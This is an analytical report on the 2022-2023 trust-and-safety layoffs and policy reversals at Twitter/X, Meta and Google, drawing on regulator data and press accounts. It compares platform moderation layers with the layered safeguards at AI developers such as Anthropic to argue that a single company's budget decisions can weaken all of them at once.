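# Trust-and-safety cuts at social media platforms as a precedent for AI safeguards

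## How platforms and AI developers layer their safeguards

Trust and safety means the staff, rules and tools an online service uses to limit abuse and harmful content. Twitter, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Google (the owner of YouTube) all built large departments for it. In 2022 and 2023, all three dismissed many of those employees and reversed many of the rules they enforced. Twitter is called X here for events after July 2023, when it changed its name.

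AI developers now protect their products much as social media platforms do, using several separate measures, or safeguard layers, each meant to stop a harm that the others miss. In each case, one company runs nearly all the layers. That makes the platform cuts a possible precedent, and it raises the question of what happens to all the layers, in either industry, when the company comes under financial or political pressure to cut back on safety.

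The vocabulary of trust and safety is loose. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, describe a field that grew up inside companies, mostly in confidence, and long had no authoritative glossary. When they drafted one, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression objected to calling trust and safety a discipline. In its view, the label just groups certain practices inside private companies, whose staff may not agree on what the problems are. Some companies put the function inside the legal department and others keep it outside. So when two companies announce cuts to trust and safety, they may be cutting different kinds of jobs.

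### One abusive post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a user replies to a stranger's holiday photo with an ethnic slur and tells her to leave the country. A series of steps determines whether the reply stays up, and different people maintain each one.

Safeguards start with a written rule. Policy staff decide what counts as hate speech and what the exceptions are, while lawyers advise on what the law requires. The Trust and Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists this work under "content policy". The exceptions are the hard part. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a slur that can be hate speech from one person and an act of self-empowerment from another. All later safeguards depend on the written policy, so editing one paragraph changes what the software should look for and what the moderators should remove, even if no staff are cut.

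Once the reply is up, a program called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate enforcement system that uses this score to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person for review. The score above which the system acts is called the threshold. A company can set more than one, such as a high threshold for automatic deletion and a lower one for sending a post to moderators.

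Engineers build and maintain these systems with help from moderators. A new classifier starts with low confidence, so moderators decide the doubtful cases, and engineers use thousands of those decisions to improve it. This work continues because slang and rules keep changing. The software is best at detecting copies of material the company already knows breaks its rules, and much worse at handling cases where a small difference changes the meaning. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of that image, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. The system should act on the screenshot and leave the corrected version alone, but it can get either one wrong.

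If our user misspells the slur and the reply scores below the threshold, the platform depends on the stranger, or someone else who sees it, to report it. The report puts the reply in a queue, through a tool that engineers also have to maintain.

That queue ends in human review, where an employed or contracted moderator decides what to do about flagged or reported content. Meta routes doubtful posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass the hardest ones up to operations or policy staff. Meta's undated page *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers at over 15,000 worldwide. Operations staff train the moderators, check the quality of their decisions and manage any outside firm that the platform hires for moderation.

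If the moderator finds a violation, the platform can delete the post, leave it up but show it to fewer people (visibility filtering), or suspend the account. Suspension achieves little if the author has many accounts. An inauthentic account is one that hides who runs it or why, such as a bot or part of a coordinated campaign. Moderators rarely recognise one from a single reply, so threat investigators trace networks of accounts and exchange information with colleagues, other organisations and the police.

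Users can appeal a moderation decision, and a person or an automated system then reviews the case again. Appeals are one of the few direct ways a company can learn that a rule or classifier is penalizing the wrong people. Meta is giving more of its review work to AI systems, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

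Platforms also face outside scrutiny. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* mention Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body that takes appeals from users of Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. They also mention that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, assesses what Meta did with the board's recommendations. Regulators have more power. Australia's online safety regulator can send a company a notice demanding information, backed by civil penalties, as eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation every six months. Much of this scrutiny relies on data that the company supplies, so it also depends on the company having its own lawyers and analysts.

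### Precision, recall and prevalence

Analysts check whether the chain of safeguards works using a few measures, including precision and recall. Precision is the share of items acted on that broke a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system caught.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives the example of a deliberately crude ten-keyword filter run on about 1.7 million reader comments from news sites. Human annotators had judged roughly 100,000 of the comments toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of which were toxic.

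- Precision = 33,000 ÷ 57,000, or about 58%.
- Recall = 33,000 ÷ 100,000, or 33%.

About four in ten of the comments the filter removed were harmless, and it missed two thirds of the toxic ones. Yet its accuracy, the share of all comments it sorted correctly, was nearly 95%. That figure is almost meaningless because only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%. The Digital Services Act calls for platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term. Wei and colleagues reasonably worry that each company will report whichever metric makes it look best.

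Unlike a word list, a classifier with a threshold lets its owner trade precision against recall. With a higher threshold, the system acts only on the posts with the highest scores, which generally raises precision but lowers recall. With a lower one, it catches more abuse but also more innocent posts. The owner has to judge which mistake is worse when setting the threshold. Changing that number is easy, while improving precision and recall together is hard technical work.

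Precision is also easier to check than recall, because an analyst can take a random sample of removals and have people label them. Checking recall requires looking for violations among all the posts that stayed up. Suppose one in every 1,000 of those posts breaks a rule. By the standard formula, a company sampling at random would need people to label roughly 96,000 posts to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value with 95% confidence. A company can reduce this work by using a classifier to sort the posts into groups and concentrating labelling where it is most informative. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method saved up to half the effort.

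Some platforms publish a different measure of what they miss. Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta's *Prevalence metric* gives the example of a prevalence of 0.20%, which means that 20 of every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the rule. Meta counts views because a post that breaks the rules may reach a million people or nobody. Google's *Transparency Report* defines a similar estimate for YouTube, the violative view rate, which excludes spam. Researchers sometimes use "prevalence" for the share of posts instead, as Wei and colleagues do, and the two figures can differ widely. For fake accounts, Meta estimates their share of monthly active accounts on Facebook.

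Removal counts and proactive rates are more familiar measures, but neither can be used for this purpose. A removal count can rise because abuse has increased, moderation has become stricter or the rules have changed. The proactive rate is the share of removals that the company's systems found before any user reported the post, so it covers only content that the company found. Facebook (2021) reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech, but admitted that this did not show what it was missing.

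Prevalence also has weaknesses. Meta's figure leaves out private messages, and for the rarest violations the company can give only an upper limit. The figure also depends on careful labelling of the sampled views, sometimes by two people with a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to more accurate labelling, not to more violence on the platform. If labelling got worse, prevalence could fall while users saw just as much abuse as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the next reports will reflect the use of AI tools in this measurement, so a rise or fall at that point may come from the change of method.

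Prevalence is therefore a self-reported figure, since the people who sample, label and calculate are employed by the same company as the people whose work they measure.

### The layers at an AI developer

Suppose the same user asks an AI chatbot to write fifty insulting replies for him. Because the developer's own product would write the replies, the developer can train the model to refuse, which is a layer of protection that platforms lack.

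Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes in some detail the safeguards for the company's Claude models. Policy staff write a usage policy, which is similar to a platform's content rules. They then work with the staff who train the model so that it declines to help with fraud or malicious code, for example, but can still discuss self-harm with care. Before release, the company tests the model with requests that clearly break the policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. When testing showed that a tool for operating a computer could help people produce and spread spam, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before launching it.

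After a model is released, classifiers handle much of the safeguarding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude that check users' prompts and also check the model's outputs, before or after delivery. Depending on the result, the company can add instructions to steer the answer, stop the answer, or warn or ban the user. Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single conversation would show, such as one customer running an automated influence campaign. Like platforms, Anthropic uses thresholds and queues for human review, according to *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated page that also mentions regular audits of the classifiers. The team responsible for these safeguards includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering,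 a mix much like a platform's.

Two more layers apply to the model as a whole. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Outside evaluators from other organisations test the model or audit the developer. Anthropic works with government bodies and private companies to test whether a model would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and its *Voluntary commitments* include outside certification of how it manages AI risks.

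The table below pairs the layers by function, which leaves open how closely the two industries match in practice.

| Layer at an AI developer | What it does | Nearest layer on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Separates permitted from forbidden uses | Written content rules |
| Training the model to refuse | Makes the model decline harmful requests | None, since users write the posts |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | Score requests and answers as they come | Classifiers on posts |
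| Account monitoring | Finds repeated or coordinated misuse and leads to warnings and bans | User reports, human review, penalties and appeals |
| Testing before release | Looks for harmful behaviour before the public has the model | A loose match: trials of new enforcement software |
| Safety framework | Ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards | None |
| Outside evaluators | Check the model or the developer from outside | Regulators, appeals bodies and researchers |

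Layered safeguards help because abuse that gets past one layer can still be caught by another, and they work best when the layers fail for separate reasons. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a budget cut or an owner's decision, weakens several layers at once. Each layer then misses more abuse, and these increases multiply across the layers.

At a platform, one budget pays for the policy staff, engineers, moderators and analysts, and one chief executive can overrule them all. The same is true at an AI developer for every row of the table except the last, and even an outside evaluator generally needs the developer's consent to test a model before release.

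## What Twitter, Meta and Google cut and reversed in 2022 and 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022, and within about a week the company had dismissed half its employees. Twitter's safety cuts are better documented than Meta's or Google's because a regulator later forced it to disclose them. Most of what outsiders know about the cuts at Meta and Google comes from journalists and former employees.

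### Twitter's staff before and after the takeover

In June 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter a legal notice asking how it dealt with online hate. X Corp., which owns the service, answered with headcounts for 24 January 2022, for the day Musk bought the company, and for 31 May 2023. eSafety published the answers in a transparency report, and its *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarises the main findings.

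| Staff worldwide | 24 Jan 2022 | 27 Oct 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change from October | Change from January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, total | 3,317 | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% | −14% |
| Engineers on these issues | 277 | 279 | 55 | −80% | −80% |
| Contracted moderators | 2,514 | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% | −8% |
| Public policy | 68 | 68 | 15 | −78% | −78% |

Twitter's total trust-and-safety headcount fell by 30% from the day of the takeover in October 2022. It fell by only 14% from January 2022, because Twitter had added 745 people in the nine months before the sale. The October baseline better shows what happened under the new owner, but the January baseline suggests that some of the cut reversed a recent expansion.

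Twitter's cuts to its trust and safety engineers did not reverse an earlier expansion. It had 277 of them in January 2022, 279 in October and 55 in May 2023. Public policy staff, who deal with governments and outside groups, went from 68 to 15, and none remained in Australia. Contracted moderators fell much less, from 2,613 to 2,305. X Corp. also said it had cut the moderators it employed directly by 52%.

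Twitter's workforce fell from 8,000 employees to 1,500, or by 81%, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety demands answers from Twitter about how it’s tackling online hate* (2023). The number of safety engineers fell by about the same proportion, but the trust-and-safety total fell by less because most of the people in it were contractors.

The total almost certainly includes those contractors, since 4,062 direct employees would have been half the company. If so, contracted moderators made up about 64% of the total in October 2022 and 81% in May 2023. Twitter kept most of its moderators, who judge individual posts, but lost most of the staff who maintain the software that finds those posts.

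Part of the 30% fall may reflect a change in which jobs Twitter counted as trust and safety. If the total includes the engineers as well, subtracting both groups leaves 526 other staff in January 2022, 1,170 in October and 489 in May 2023. This remainder would include directly employed moderators, investigators and operations staff. It may really have doubled and then more than halved within 16 months, though.

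eSafety did not verify the figures. It had given X Corp. two extensions, and it still found several of the answers that arrived by the deadline incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant. X Corp. then supplied further information to fill some of the gaps. A company has little reason to exaggerate its safety cuts to a regulator, however, and a counting error is an unlikely explanation for the loss of four in five engineers. The smaller changes, such as the one in contracted moderators, are less certain.

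### Why estimates of Twitter's cuts differ so much

The first public figure was much lower than 30%. After the mass layoffs of 4 November 2022, Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of safety, tweeted that the layoffs had affected about 15% of the trust-and-safety organisation, compared with about 50% of the whole company. He added that front-line moderators were the least affected. Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’* presents the tweet as an attempt to calm activists and advertisers.

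Roth's 15% figure covered only one round of layoffs. He resigned later that month, and by 29 November he was saying publicly that Twitter no longer had enough staff for safety work (Dang and Paul, 2022, *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk*). If the 15% applied to the total that X Corp. later gave eSafety, it would be about 600 people, or half of the 1,213 the company had lost by the following May. This comparison is rough because Roth may have counted only employees, not contractors.

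Many Twitter contractors lost their jobs on Saturday 12 November 2022. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) interviewed one of them, Melissa Ingle, a data scientist on Twitter's civic integrity team, for *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts*. She wrote algorithms to find political misinformation in the US, Brazil, Japan and other countries. That Saturday she found she couldn't open her work email, and two hours later the firm that had hired her confirmed her job was over.

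Twitter never said how many contractors it had dismissed. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the number above 3,000. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer estimated that roughly 4,400 of 5,500 had been dismissed, according to Fortune (2022).

Newton's estimate is hard to reconcile with X Corp.'s headcounts. If 4,400 of 5,500 contractors left, 1,100 remained, yet X Corp. reported more than twice as many contracted moderators six months later. Many of the dismissed contractors may have had other jobs, which could explain part of the gap. Axios' *Elon Musk culls Twitter contractors after mass employee layoffs* (2022) describes cuts "in various fields, including content moderation", and Ingle was closer to an engineer than a moderator. But even if all 1,100 remaining contractors were moderators, the figures would still conflict.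 Perhaps the 5,500 left out moderators at some outsourcing firms, Twitter hired replacements over the winter, or one of the numbers is wrong.

Twitter made more cuts on 6 January 2023, this time among its employees. Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, reported that at least a dozen people in Dublin and Singapore lost their jobs, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and the senior director of revenue policy. The company also cut workers from the teams handling misinformation policy, appeals and state media, according to Wagner's unnamed sources.

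Ella Irwin, who had taken over as head of trust and safety, confirmed some of the cuts but disputed parts of this account. She said the company had merged teams and removed roles in areas with too little work, but had added staff for appeals. The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* quotes her as saying that Twitter still had "thousands of people" on content moderation and had not cut the teams doing that work daily. Her account fits the headcounts that X Corp. later gave eSafety, although both come from the same company.

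A dozen jobs is few next to 4,062, but some of these people ran a function for a whole region. X Corp. told eSafety that its trust-and-safety staff had fallen by 45% in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 30% worldwide. It also said that no full-time employee anywhere worked only on hateful conduct, although broader teams covered the subject.

In June 2023, five months after Irwin had counted thousands of people, Roth called Twitter's trust-and-safety work "nonexistent" in an interview that Poynter (2023) published. He said that a "vanishingly small number" of his former staff remained. Only one person was left from his core team of policy staff and investigators.

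The two were talking about different groups. Roth had led an organisation of 220 employees, while outside firms employed thousands of moderators. He said in the same interview that estimates of Twitter's safety workforce could range from 200 to several thousand, depending on whether they included engineers, designers, operations staff and contractors. Twitter could therefore have lost nearly all of Roth's group while keeping most of its contracted moderators.

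### Layoffs at Meta, Google and Twitch

Meta's layoffs were larger, and their effect on safety work is harder to measure. It cut 21,000 jobs in two rounds, about 11,000 in November 2022 and 10,000 in the spring of 2023. The second round came in waves. Meta said it had cut about 4,000 technical workers in April, leaving roughly 6,000 cuts for business and other non-technical roles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *As Meta keeps cutting jobs, some warn misinformation could surge*.

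Those non-technical roles included teams for content moderation, policy and regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in March that he wanted a higher ratio of engineers to other staff. Meta's safety engineers may therefore have been more likely to keep their jobs than its policy specialists, whereas at Twitter both groups lost about four-fifths of their people.

Meta has not disclosed how many of the 21,000 worked on safety. Duffy (2023) reported in *‘It’s an especially bad time’* that the company declined to answer questions about which teams it was cutting. At least six current and former Meta employees with trust and safety experience told The Washington Post (republished in The Spokesman-Review) that severe cuts there could weaken the company's response to misinformation and foreign influence campaigns. These were predictions, and most of the employees spoke anonymously,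 so their accounts are weaker evidence than a headcount would be. Two people also said that Meta had already laid off employees who worked on artificial intelligence policy. CNBC reported in 2023 that the company had dropped a fact-checking tool it was developing.

Brian Fishman, one of the critics, had once led Meta's work against terrorist and hate groups. He agreed that capacity was "really, really critical", but said he had left partly because the organisation had become "slow and bloated". Its staff had argued for years about how to treat the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", when users applied it to people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. Having more staff had not sped up the decision. Zuckerberg also argued that a smaller company could decide faster.

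Meta responded to the concerns by saying that it continued to invest in its "industry-leading integrity efforts" and that 40,000 people worked on safety and security. The 40,000 figure can't settle whether Meta cut its safety staff, because it comes without an earlier count or a breakdown by job. Twitter's total would also have looked fairly healthy to someone who didn't know about the engineers.

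Moderation for Meta also shrank outside the company. In January 2023, Meta's main moderation subcontractor in Africa announced that it was cutting 200 employees as part of its own withdrawal from content review, PYMNTS reported.

The clearest report of cuts at Google concerns Jigsaw, a unit that builds content moderation tools and studies what it calls "threats to open societies". PYMNTS wrote that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reportedly cut Jigsaw's workforce by at least a third in early 2023. This may have reduced Google's capacity to develop new tools, but it is poor evidence about staffing at YouTube, because other teams moderate that platform.

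Twitch, the livestreaming service owned by Amazon, cut some of its trust and safety and responsible AI staff. A former employee told Duffy that Twitch had recently hired more contractors to handle user reports, and thought this had made managers comfortable with cutting their own safety staff. The same person said the team had begun to plan ahead and rewrite policies so that users could understand them, which contractors working through a queue of reports can't do.

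This is one person's account of one company, but it matches Twitter's figures, in which contracted moderators also outlasted employees. Job advertisements on Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title were also down 70% in early 2023 from January 2022, according to PYMNTS. The drop suggests that few companies were rebuilding their safety teams, but it doesn't show that the teams had shrunk by a similar amount, because advertisements measure hiring and not headcount.

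### The rule reversals

Companies also changed what the remaining staff had to enforce. In November 2022, Musk polled Twitter users on whether to reinstate suspended accounts that had not "broken the law or engaged in egregious spam". The wording made no exception for accounts suspended for hateful conduct. After 72% voted yes, Musk announced on 24 November that an "amnesty" would start the following week, according to AP's *Musk says granting amnesty to suspended Twitter accounts*. He had reinstated former president Donald Trump after a similar poll the weekend before.

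The figure usually given for the amnesty is 62,000 accounts. According to the original Platformer report, quoted by 9to5Mac, Twitter had "begun the process" of reinstating roughly 62,000 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each, including 75 with over a million. The figure therefore covers only large accounts, and their reinstatement was still at an early stage. Later summaries, including eSafety's, give it as the number of accounts that Twitter had reinstated worldwide.

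X Corp. gave eSafety a different number, saying it had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between 25 November 2022 and 31 May 2023, which eSafety understood to mean accounts in Australia. Twitter had suspended 194 of them, or about 3%, for hateful conduct. The company did not put any of the 6,103 reinstated accounts under extra scrutiny.

X Corp.'s figure of 6,103 probably includes small accounts as well as large ones, since Australia is unlikely to have a tenth of Twitter's large accounts. It therefore shouldn't be treated as part of the 62,000. If it does include small accounts, and if eSafety was right that it covers only Australia, the worldwide number of reinstated accounts was probably much higher than 62,000.

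Twitter also abandoned its ban on harmful COVID-19 misinformation that November. It had used the rule often. Fortune cited about 1,400 account suspensions on COVID-related grounds, compared with four under the civic integrity rules. Without the rule, even a larger team of moderators would have had no grounds to remove a post merely for a false claim about vaccines.

During the same weeks, Twitter began selling its blue tick, which had marked accounts of public interest whose identity the company had checked. The tick went on sale in November 2022 as part of a subscription called Twitter Blue. Twitter stopped selling it within days, when some buyers impersonated companies and public figures, and resumed in December. Selling the tick removed a sign that had helped users recognise impostors. X Corp. told eSafety that subscribers had to follow the same rules as everyone else and that it did not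 artificially amplify any individual account.

In April 2023, Twitter formalised its use of visibility filtering, which limits a post's reach, under the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Musk had announced the principle the previous November. Twitter would filter some hateful posts instead of deleting them, and would label those posts publicly. Filtering can prevent much of the harm if the system finds the post early, but anyone who looks for the post can still see it, and the author faces a milder penalty. The policy also makes removal counts harder to compare with those of earlier years.

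In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing videos that claimed fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election. YouTube said it wanted both to protect users and to provide "a home for open discussion and debate", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The tech platforms have surrendered in the fight over election-related misinformation* (2023).

In August 2023, X said it would accept paid political advertisements from US candidates, reversing an earlier ban, according to The Jakarta Post's *Tech giants roll back misinformation curbs ahead of 2024 polls* (2023).

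The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that Meta also allowed advertisers to claim that past elections, including 2020, were rigged, but not current or upcoming ones. This change was narrower than YouTube's reversal, which applied to any user's video. NDTV reported that September that Facebook had also changed its fact-checking controls.

### Free Press's count of 17 policies

In December 2023, the US advocacy group Free Press (2023) announced that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had "removed 17 policies that had guarded against hate and disinformation". The number is more useful as a summary of the year than as a measurement, partly because the announcement does not list the 17 policies.

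*Big Tech Backslide* (Benavidez, 2023) treats policy rollbacks, layoffs and the reinstatement of extremist accounts under separate headings. Its count of 17 should therefore include only policy rollbacks, not the staff cuts or Trump's return to Twitter.

But "removed" seems too strong for some of these changes. The report's author, Nora Benavidez, testified to the Canadian parliament on the day it came out. In her written statement, Benavidez (2023) said the three companies had "weakened" their policies on political advertising. A weaker policy may still forbid a lot, as Meta's rule on claims about elections did.

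According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she also said that the companies had weakened their privacy policies to give AI tools access to user data. Privacy policies do not guard against hate or disinformation, so if the 17 include such changes, the count is broader than described in the announcement.

A count of removals also gives every policy equal weight. Allowing candidates to buy advertisements counts as much as ending a ban on COVID-19 misinformation, although the two affect very different amounts of content. The count also leaves out rules that the companies kept, tightened or added. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a dated list from the University of Pittsburgh, covers both loosened and tightened rules. One entry for November 2024 records that Meta extended a ban on new election advertisements until after the polls had closed.

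In July 2023, PolitiFact reached a milder conclusion, that most of the election misinformation policies at YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta had not changed since the US midterm elections of November 2022. Both findings can be right, since PolitiFact looked only at election rules and published five months earlier. It also found that enforcement was inconsistent and that layoffs had hindered fact-checking, neither of which would appear in a count of written policies.

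Free Press's evidence shows that three large companies loosened some of their rules within about a year. It does not show how much protection users lost, which can't be measured by counting policies.

The group's other headline number, more than 40,000 dismissed employees and contractors, covers more than safety staff. It looks like a sum of company-wide layoffs. Meta cut 21,000 jobs, Twitter's workforce fell by about 6,500, and Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, for a total of about 39,500. The 40,000 figure is unrelated to the 40,000 people Meta said it had working on safety and security. Free Press says only that "many" of the losses were on trust-and-safety teams. At Twitter, the only company with a published breakdown, the number of trust-and-safety staff fell by 1,213, including contractors.

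## The cost and political pressures behind the cuts

The cuts of 2022 and 2023 had more than one cause. Financial pressure explains most of the layoffs, but falling revenue is a poor explanation for reinstating suspended accounts. Musk's own convictions explain much of the change to Twitter's rules. Political pressure came mostly later, and it explains Meta's 2025 rule changes better than it explains the layoffs.

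### Losses at Twitter and falling revenue at Meta

On 4 November 2022, the day of Twitter's mass layoffs, Musk tweeted that there was "no choice when the company is losing over $4M/day", as Firstpost reported. Fortune (2022) reported that he gave no details of the losses, and that an internal document obtained by Reuters put them at $3 million a day "with all spending and revenue considered". Although both figures came from inside the company, either would mean a large loss, about $1.5 billion or $1.1 billion over a year.

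Some of the pressure to cut came from how Musk had paid for Twitter. He borrowed about $13 billion of the price from banks, but Twitter owed the money. At an illustrative interest rate of 8.5%, that debt would cost the company about $1.1 billion a year, or $3 million a day. It isn't clear whether either loss figure includes interest.

Musk wanted savings across Twitter and told staff to find $1 billion a year, partly by giving up servers the company kept for surges in traffic. By Roth's count, safety teams were cut less than most in the first round of layoffs. But by the following May, Twitter had lost about four-fifths of both its safety engineers and its whole workforce.

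These proportions suggest a company-wide cut more than a plan to cut safety engineers in particular. Cutting the engineers' salaries would also have saved little compared with Twitter's losses. Twitter lost 224 safety engineers, and at an assumed $300,000 a year each, their salaries would total about $67 million, less than 5% of the annual loss Musk claimed.

Meta, by contrast, was still very profitable. But in the summer of 2022 it reported its first ever quarterly fall in revenue, and a bigger one followed in the autumn (Fortune, 2022). When it announced its layoffs that November, its shares traded at around $100, down from over $300 a year earlier, according to DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff*.

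Zuckerberg explained the first round in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees* (2022). He had expected the surge in online shopping during the pandemic to last, and had spent accordingly. Revenue then came in far below his expectations because of the economic downturn, stronger competition and "ads signal loss", meaning that Apple's new privacy rules had restricted the data used to target advertisements. He wrote that Meta had already cut budgets, perks and office space before the layoffs. He said recruiters would lose a disproportionate number of jobs, but did not mention content moderation.

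Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency". In March, he announced the second round of layoffs and told staff to prepare for the possibility that the "new economic reality" would last many years, according to WHYY's *Facebook parent Meta slashes 10,000 jobs in its ‘Year of Efficiency’*. Investors seemed to like the plan, and by 20 April Meta's shares had risen more than 70% since the start of the year, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of shattering the ‘morale and confidence’*. Meta kept cutting while its shares rose, so the earlier fall in its share price can't fully explain the second round.

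Zuckerberg promised that Meta would keep meeting its "critical and legal obligations", The Spokesman-Review reported. This promise probably protected safety work required by law more than work Meta had taken on voluntarily. Meta had expanded its policy and safety teams after scandals over Russian interference in the 2016 US election and over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained millions of users' data, and both scandals were at least five years old by 2023.

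### Musk's convictions and his control of Twitter

In April 2022, the day after Twitter agreed to the sale, Musk tweeted that by "free speech" he meant speech that the law allows, and that he opposed censorship going far beyond the law. US law allows most hateful speech and most false claims about vaccines. On this view, many of Twitter's content rules were wrong no matter how well or cheaply the company enforced them.

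This conviction explains the amnesty for suspended accounts better than cost does. Reinstating users who were already banned saves almost nothing, creates more work for the remaining moderators and may put off advertisers. The motive for ending the ban on COVID-19 misinformation is less clear, because Twitter also saved the work of enforcing it. Twitter sold the blue tick mainly as a new source of income.

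Private ownership let Musk act on his views quickly. Twitter's previous chief executive had answered to a board elected by public shareholders, and the company had published quarterly accounts. Musk dissolved the board, became the sole director and took the shares off the stock exchange. Nobody inside Twitter could then overrule him, and outsiders no longer had quarterly accounts to check claims like the $4 million a day.

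Safety teams aren't necessarily much better protected at a public company, though. Meta has a board and public shareholders, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, and the other investors bid up the shares while he was making cuts. Twitter's public shareholders voted to sell the company to Musk months after he tweeted his view of free speech. A board might have slowed Musk down or made him explain himself, but there is little reason to think it would have protected the safety teams from layoffs.

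### Why one decision reached so many safeguards

A platform's safeguard layers share one budget and one chief executive, so an order to cut every department by the same percentage can make several layers fail together, even if nobody intends to weaken safety.

Safety teams are also at a disadvantage when managers decide whom to keep. An advertising team can point to the revenue it brings in. A team that stops a wave of scams saves users money and spares the company some bad publicity, but the accounts show neither benefit as revenue and list the team's salaries as a cost. One Meta employee told The Washington Post that the "nightmare scenario" was the slow decay of "processes that nobody thinks about because they work".

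Safety work may still pay for itself, but too slowly to show up in quarterly accounts. In *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (2024), Motyl and Ellingson describe experiments in which Meta's researchers withheld algorithmic protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of these users became less active, and some quit. Users with the strongest protections became more active over time. But Motyl and Ellingson also say that Meta often resisted protections that reduced short-term engagement.

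If that is right, a manager judged on this quarter's figures could cut protections and look successful, leaving a successor to deal with the loss of users. Motyl and Ellingson both work with the Integrity Institute, which represents trust-and-safety professionals, and they give no effect sizes in the article. The experiments tested software settings, not staffing, so they can't show how many employees Meta could cut without losing users. Meta later made such a trade-off explicit when it limited how much revenue its staff could give up by acting against scam advertisers.

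### Whether rivals copied Twitter

The simplest explanation for the layoffs at Twitter, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft is that all four companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced the same downturn. Meta announced its first layoffs five days after Twitter's, which is too little time to plan the dismissal of 11,000 people in many countries in response, and Zuckerberg's memo extended a hiring freeze that was already in place. Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs at around the same time as Alphabet's layoffs in early 2023, according to Prakash. Microsoft's main business is selling software, so it had little reason to copy Musk's approach to moderation.

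Musk's example may still have made later cuts easier. In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Musk's rival Zuckerberg praised him for removing layers of management and bringing engineers closer to the top. He said this had probably been good for the industry because other executives had been shy about making similar changes they wanted. His comments were about management, however, and not moderation.

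The evidence that platforms copied each other is much clearer for rules than for layoffs. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users, "similar to X". Meta's 2022 layoffs look like a response to the market, but it deliberately copied part of its 2025 policy from X.

### The political and legal campaign against moderation

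Republican politicians had accused the platforms of political bias for years, especially after several of them banned Donald Trump in January 2021. The pressure grew after the layoffs began. In December 2022, Musk started giving selected internal Twitter documents to journalists, who published them as the Twitter Files. The first set concerned Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a New York Post story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter. It showed employees disagreeing about whether their own rules justified the block. Matt Taibbi, who published that set, wrote that he had seen no evidence that the government was involved in the decision.

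Musk had already dismissed half of Twitter's employees when the Twitter Files were published, so the files can't have caused those cuts, though they may have helped him justify them afterwards.

In February 2023, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft for their companies' communications with the government about moderation. The subpoenas came between Meta's two rounds of layoffs, so they could in principle have influenced the second, but Zuckerberg explained both rounds in terms of revenue and efficiency. More likely, the subpoenas made safety work more expensive and less attractive, since companies had to pay lawyers to collect the documents and employees could expect politicians to read their emails.

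The main lawsuit was *Missouri v. Biden*, in which Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users claimed that federal officials had unlawfully pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A federal judge in Louisiana restricted officials' contact with the platforms in July 2023, after most of the layoffs were over.

The Supreme Court reversed that outcome on 26 June 2024 in the same case, by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an order against the officials, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. Standing is the right to bring a case, and it requires an injury that the defendant caused or is likely to cause. The plaintiffs had to show that a platform would probably soon restrict one of them because of a particular official's actions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this "a tall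 order" on the evidence, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

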